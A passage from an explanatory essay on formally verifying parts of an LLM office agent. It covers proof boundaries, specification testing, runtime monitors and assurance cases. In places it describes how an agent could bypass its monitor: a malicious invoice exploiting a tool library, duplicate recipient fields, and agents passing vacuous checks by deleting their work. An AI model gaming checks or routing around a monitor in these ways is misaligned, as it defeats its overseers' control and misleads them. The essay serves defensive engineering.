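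He also thinks some software has no complete definition of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify an engine precisely, but whether a seat is comfortable depends on the people who sit in it. In the office agent, the policy engine is like the car's engine, and a summary for the finance team is more like the seat.

### What could come inside an agent's boundary

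If a company could get proofs this cheaply, it could verify much more of the office agent than the loop and the policy engine:

| Part of the agent | What a proof could cover | What would stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Output parser | No crash or memory error on any text up to a set size | Correct parsing, until someone defines it precisely |
| Loop and policy engine | The compiled code, without trusting a compiler or Python | Whether the rules match what the owner wants |
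| Tools that open invoices and archives | No crash or memory error on any file up to a set size | Whether a converted file or summary is accurate |
| Connection to the mail server | Selected security properties of the encryption | Who has the password |
| Sandbox and operating system | Particular functions, or a small kernel such as seL4 | Most of Linux, and the settings an administrator chooses |
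| Model | The software that runs it | Its judgement |

An agent's tools may benefit most from proofs written by AI. Suppose a supplier's invoice is a file designed to exploit a memory error in the library that opens it. The attacker could then run code inside the agent's process and contact the mail server without going through the verified loop. No proof about the loop would prevent this, because the attack breaks the assumption of effect exclusivity. A proof that the library has no memory errors would prevent it, even if nobody has specified what the library should do with a valid invoice.

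Proofs about tools can therefore reduce the share of failures that bypass the monitor. They can't stop an administrator from giving every process the mail server's password, or stop the model from misusing actions it is allowed to take, for example by sending Ben a false account number.

Proofs that take little work also make it practical to verify parts that change often. If the company updates its spreadsheet tool every week, an AI could try to prove that each new version never crashes, since the property to prove stays the same. But whenever the company changes what the agent may email, someone who understands the business has to check that the new specification is right, however quickly an AI can prove that the code meets it.

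## How should a partly verified agent be tested and described?

Even when the specifications are right, the company has to describe its proofs accurately. It might want to sum up the office agent in one number, such as "95% formally verified".

Suppose the agent has 10,000 lines of code. An AI has proved that the 9,500 lines that convert spreadsheets never crash, but the 500 lines that read files and send email are unverified. The company could accurately say that 95% of the code is verified, yet the agent could still email the salary file to a stranger. If the company instead verified only a 300-line policy engine that controls every file read and every email, the verified share would fall to 3%, but the proof would address the harm the company fears.

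Counting requirements has the same problem. *Lean4Agent* (2026) models agents' workflows in Lean. Formal or external tools can check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in its test workflows, or 89%, and a language model has to judge the rest. But readers can't tell from the 89% that the proof about a workflow, which is done before the agent runs, assumes that the model completes each step successfully.

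A more informative measure is coverage, meaning how much of the program a proof depends on. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a tool that measures this for Dafny. When the solver finishes a proof, it can list the facts it used. If a line of code contributed to none of them, a programmer could change that line arbitrarily and the proof would still succeed. Silva and colleagues tested the tool on AI-written programs whose specifications people had already graded. Whenever it flagged a postcondition as weak, the graders agreed, but it flagged only 13 of the 34 programs with weak postconditions. Low coverage is therefore a good reason to examine a specification, but high coverage is little evidence that the specification is strong enough.

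### What to report instead

A useful description of a partly verified agent lists:

- the properties that the developers proved
- each kind of effect the agent can have on the outside world, and whether the verified component controls it
- the assumptions behind the proofs, with the evidence for each
- the date, and the exact versions of the software and rules.

The list of effects should include rare ones, because an attacker who finds one uncontrolled route can use it every time.

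Engineers have kept such lists of assumptions for industrial software. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, describe a large safety-critical system that they call Project X. Its user interface program has 61,000 lines in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and 26,000 lines in C that the SPARK tools can't analyse. The team listed what the SPARK proofs assumed about the C code and checked each assumption in another way:

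| Assumption about the C code | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Both languages use matching data types | A program generated both sets of definitions from one description |
| Functions have no side effects | Automatic analysis |
| Outputs stay within the expected range | Review and tests |
| Functions do what their contracts require | Review and tests |
| The code has no run-time errors | Tests |

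Kanig and colleagues say this worked reliably, but keeping the records up to date through several redesigns took a lot of time and money. They therefore propose that verification tools should output their assumptions in a standard form. For the office agent, one entry might be:

> (the engine approves only paths inside the folder) and (the file tool opens the approved path) and (no link leads out of the folder) → the file tool opens only files inside the folder

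A program can search such entries for unchecked assumptions. If an administrator adds a link to the payroll folder, the program can also list every claim that no longer has support.

The assumptions must also be compatible with each other. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* gives the example of a guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, combined with a rule that lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. Finding one possible situation in which all the assumptions hold rules out such a contradiction.

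### Testing a specification

A specification needs tests of its own, and *IronSpec* offers three kinds for specifications in Dafny.

The simplest check looks for inputs and outputs that the specification leaves out. Suppose a function should sort a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. The tool flags this postcondition because it never mentions the input. The check doesn't run the verifier, yet it led to five of the ten bugs that IronSpec's developers found. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where the specifications of the main encryption and decryption functions would have accepted code that always returned a single zero byte. The library's code appeared to be correct.

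Another method resembles a unit test. A tester picks an example that the specification should reject, such as sorting 42, 1, 500 into 42, 500, and has the verifier prove that the specification rejects it. This method exposed three bugs in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on a shared record even if some of them are malicious. One bug gave attackers too little power, and the other two made the specification too loose elsewhere. The bugs had hidden each other, so when the testers corrected the first, the safety proof failed and they could construct an attack that broke the safety property.

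The third method is mutation testing, which makes small changes on purpose and checks whether the verifier notices:

1. The tool changes one detail of the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than".
2. It discards the new version if it is no stricter than the original or if it is vacuous.
3. It reruns the whole proof with the code unchanged.
4. If the proof still succeeds, the code meets a stricter specification than the original, and a person decides whether the original should have been stricter.

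Mutation testing helped find two of the ten bugs. One was in a verified file server, where a version that always returned an error would still have met the specification. Across all the experiments, 61 changed specifications survived, of which 13 were false alarms. Each of the QBFT parts tested took 80 to 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers, so a team should probably run the simple check first.

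One of IronSpec's changes replaces "is in" with "is not in", which would probably have exposed the vacuous rule in the PocketFlow experiment. The list of tool calls there was always empty, so the proof should succeed whether the rule requires every listed tool to be permitted or every listed tool to be forbidden.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) change the code instead, as the testing kit for verified distributed systems does. In one example, a function should return every element two lists have in common. They deleted the part that adds elements to the result, so the function always returned an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it. The specification required every returned element to be in both lists, but didn't require the function to return all such elements. They ran their tool on 794 programs, examined by hand 284 changes that Dafny still accepted, and found five weak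 specifications. Dafny can also accept a change because it doesn't affect what the program does, so people have to check which accepted changes reveal a weak specification.

Mutation testing may not help when the code and the specification contain the same mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written code for an encryption method called FrodoKEM. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof and the tests for the smallest version, but tests of the larger versions against published answers revealed the mistake. The office agent can similarly be tested against examples from someone who knows the business, such as "the agent must not open `/work/reports-private/salaries.txt`". That example would catch the prefix mistake even if the code and the specification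 both contained it.

### Proofs that would support any conclusion

Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable, so one can test for them by trying to prove something false. *KaPilot* (2026), a tool that writes specifications for Rust code, adds a postcondition that is always false and runs the verifier again. The verifier should now reject the program, and if it doesn't, the specification is vacuous.

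*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar check that replaces a mathematical theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The check's developers added it after a mistake in the formal statement of a theorem about Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The statement had been translated back into ordinary language and had passed a comparison with the original. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other.

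Neither check would have caught PocketFlow's vacuous rule, because the assumptions there were consistent. Each rule therefore needs its own test, such as the one Moon and Varshney proposed.

Ordinary checks can be vacuous too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) built software that accepts an agent's work only after an independent check. They found 47 checks in their own published catalogue that a missing file or value could satisfy, so an agent could pass by deleting what it was supposed to produce. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to law reports it was programmed to recognize, so it never examined an invented case from any other report.

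Once repaired, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the checks and tried new kinds of damage, and the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. The earlier perfect score mostly showed that the developers had fixed the faults those tests could find. A company that tests its agent's rules should likewise hold back some kinds of test until it has finished its repairs.

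### Fuzzing the code around the proof

Verified code often depends on unverified libraries. Fedchin points out in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* that an incorrect description of such a library can introduce bugs even if the library and the compiler are correct. The toolkit therefore generates tests automatically for the compiled program.

Most fuzzers look for crashes, but the worst fault in the office agent's interface code would be a silent mismatch between what the policy engine approves and what the tool does. A fuzzer could look for this in four steps:

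1. Generate requests with awkward features, such as double dots, line breaks and repeated fields.
2. Record the path or recipient that the policy engine approves.
3. Record the file that the operating system opens, or the address that a dummy mail server receives.
4. Report any difference.

For example, a request might contain two `recipient` fields, one with Ben's address and one with a stranger's. If the engine reads the first field and the mail tool reads the last, the engine approves an email to Ben and the tool sends it to the stranger.

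The results from distributed systems and lean-zip suggest that such testing works, but they don't show what share of the faults in an agent's interface code a fuzzer would find.

### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

Tests before release can't catch an assumption that becomes false later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks an agent's obligations separately from the assumptions about its surroundings. In one example, an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisations. If the service supplies an invalid one, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a failure by the agent.

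In the office agent, one assumption could be that the mail tool sends each message only to the approved recipient. The monitor could check this by comparing the tool's receipt with the approved request. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result breaks an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. The monitor would therefore detect a wrong recipient only after the email was sent, though it could still stop the next one.

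On customer service tasks in seven fields, ContrAgent raised the rate at which an agent correctly avoided forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. These figures measure how well ContrAgent restrains an agent, not how often it detects a broken assumption. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

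*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) also starts from the problem that a proof may stop applying after deployment. The tool records an agent's actions, learns how often each one leads to another, and uses a model checker to estimate the agent's chance of success and the number of steps it will need. A sudden fall in the estimated chance of success could warn an operator that something has changed, but the tool doesn't check a proof's assumptions, so it wouldn't show which one had failed. Koohestani shows how to connect the tool to an agent that repairs programs, but doesn't report any faults that the tool caught.

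*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* notes that a monitor can check only what it can observe, so the office agent's monitor would miss a change such as Ben's forwarding rule. When the monitor does detect a broken assumption, the agent should stop or switch to a smaller set of actions for which the proof still holds.

### Which tests can a proof replace?

Aviation regulators already give credit for partial proofs. DO-178C is the standard for software on commercial aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 explains when formal verification can replace testing. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how Airbus and Dassault-Aviation have used this approach:

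| What the developers must show | Can a proof replace the usual tests? |
|---|---|
| Each function meets its detailed requirements | Yes. Airbus did this for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M |
| The program copes with abnormal inputs | Yes. Dassault-Aviation has tried this on flight control software for business jets |
| The tests have exercised all the code | This no longer applies, but four other checks take its place |
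| The program works on the real hardware | No. Airbus still runs integration tests, including tests of timing |

The four replacement checks address ways a proof can mislead. Developers must show that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption. They must show that the requirements define an output for every input. They must also look for unintended data flows and for code that serves no requirement. DO-333 requires a review or another non-formal analysis to find such code. If the developers proved a property of the source code, they also need evidence that it still holds after compilation.

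Airbus found that proofs took less effort overall than the tests they replaced, mainly because proofs are easy to repeat when the software changes. A standard permits this substitution, but according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the agency expected developers to need more guidance and commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

The Common Criteria define seven levels of assurance for evaluating computer security products. The highest, EAL7, is titled "Formally verified design and tested" and requires both proofs and tests. "Formally verified" describes the design, not the code. Developers must prove that formal descriptions of the product agree with each other, but the link from those descriptions to the finished program depends partly on other evidence. The level indicates how thoroughly evaluators checked the developer's claims, not how much those claims cover. The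 international version of these levels has a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

These schemes were designed for software in general or for aircraft, not for AI agents. ETSI's *Adding Formal Verification as Mitigation for Secure design and development*, a proposal for a European standard on operating systems, was not designed for agents either. It would give credit to developers who prove all the security-relevant parts of a product correct. An evaluator would have to run the prover successfully and find the specification "a convincing abstract description of the product". The second condition would suit agents well because it makes a person responsible for judging the specification. But the requirement to prove every security-relevant part would exclude any agent whose security depends on its model's behaviour. A standard for agents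 would need to give credit for proving a named property within a named boundary.

### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is an explicit argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, as the Project X team did. A small part of the office agent's case might look like this:

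- Claim: even if an attacker controls the model, the agent can't read files outside the reports folder.
  - The policy engine approves only paths inside the folder. Evidence: a proof.
  - The file tool opens exactly the path that the engine approved. Evidence: fuzzing.
  - No link in the folder leads outside it. Evidence: a check whenever the agent starts.
  - The agent has no other way to read files. Evidence: a review of the sandbox settings and an attempt to get around them.

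The proof supports one of the four branches, and the main claim loses its support if any branch fails. Reviewers can also use the tree to see where to object. They might, for instance, suggest a fifth condition that the developers forgot.

Winikoff made a similar argument in *Assurance of Agent Systems* (2010), long before agents used language models. He gave an informal proof that a robot collecting rubbish on a grid eventually clears it all. The proof uses a number that falls as the robot works and reaches zero when the grid is clean, and it holds only if nobody drops more rubbish in the meantime. Winikoff concluded that verification alone is too narrow to give people confidence in an agent, and proposed combining it with testing.

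*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most work on monitoring agents describes individual safeguards but doesn't connect them to requirements, simulations and evidence that an auditor could use.

### A boundary statement for the office agent

The company can condense its assurance case into a one-page statement of what its proofs cover. This invented example is for version 2.3 of the office agent with version 14 of its rules, dated 5 December 2026. The agent can read reports, search the user's mailbox and email ten listed colleagues. It has no shell.

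| Status | Statement | Evidence or other safeguard | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Whatever actions the model requests, the engine approves only file paths inside `/work/reports/` | Dafny proof, rerun for every release | The engine or rules change |
| Proved | Whatever actions the model requests, the engine approves email only to the ten listed addresses | Dafny proof, rerun for every release | The engine or rules change |
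| Tested | The rules refuse the finance team's examples of forbidden actions | 60 examples and mutation testing, with every survivor reviewed | The rules change |
| Tested | The tools use exactly the path and recipient that the engine approved | 24 hours of fuzzing, with no mismatch | The parser or a tool changes |
| Assumed | No link in the reports folder leads outside it | Automatic check | The agent starts |
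| Assumed | The agent can't send email without the engine's approval | Sandbox review, and comparison with the mail server's own records | Weekly, and when settings change |
| Assumed | The ten addresses belong to current staff | Review by the finance manager | Monthly, and when someone leaves |
| Assumed | Dafny, Python, Linux and the hardware work correctly | Wide use and security updates, but no proof | An update or security warning appears |
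| Uncovered | Whether emails and summaries are true | Staff phone suppliers to confirm new account numbers | Every change of account |
| Uncovered | Whether an approved email reveals private information from a report or the mailbox | Staff keep salary data out of both | Monthly |
| Uncovered | What colleagues do with the emails they receive | Staff training | Yearly |
| Uncovered | Whether another program can learn the mail password by timing the processor | The password is on a separate machine | The hardware changes |

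Few people will read the whole table, so the company also needs a short version for its staff:

> We have proved that version 2.3 approves file reads only inside the reports folder and email only to ten listed colleagues. Nothing checks whether what it writes is true.

Ben needs the second sentence most, because he still has to phone the supplier.
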